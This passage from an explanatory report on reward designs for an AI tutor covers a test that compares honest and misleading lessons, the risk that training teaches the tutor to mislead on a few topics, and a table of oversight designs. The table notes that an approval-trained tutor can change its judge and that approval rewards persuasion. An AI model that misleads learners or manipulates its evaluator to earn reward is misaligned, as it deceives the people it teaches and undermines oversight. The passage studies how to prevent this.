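The test takes little effort because developers can run it before training anything. But an unconvincing misleading lesson would make almost any reward look safe, and models trained to be honest often argue poorly for falsehoods. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* required debaters to stick to an assigned line of reasoning, partly because they might otherwise have drifted toward agreement. A tutor already trained on approval would provide a tougher comparison.

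A good average can also hide failures on a few topics. If the honest lesson earns more on 95 topics and the misleading one earns more on five, training may teach the tutor to mislead people about those five. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues recommend looking at the worst cases for this reason. Developers can run the test only on topics where they already know the truth, because otherwise they can't tell which lesson is honest.

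The table compares the main designs. "Reach" means what the reward can do on questions that nobody can check.

| Reward | Data needed | Dependence on the judge | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | The judge's reactions | Complete, and the tutor can change the judge | Applies everywhere, but rewards persuasion |
| Held-out | New questions with known answers | Uses the judge's answers, not opinions | None directly; good teaching has to carry over |
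| Outside grader | Transcripts and knowledgeable graders | Moves from the judge to the grader | As far as the grader's knowledge |
| Hindsight | Real or simulated outcomes | The judge must recognise a bad outcome | As far as the simulator is accurate |
| Second tutor | A capable critic, but no answer key | The judge must check the objections | Promising, but largely untested |
| Checkable explanations | Known answers to train the verifier | A weaker model replaces the judge in training | Has to carry over, and only where reasons fit into words |
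| Approval only if the facts are right | A way to check statements or verdicts | The judge still sets the reward once the facts pass | None |
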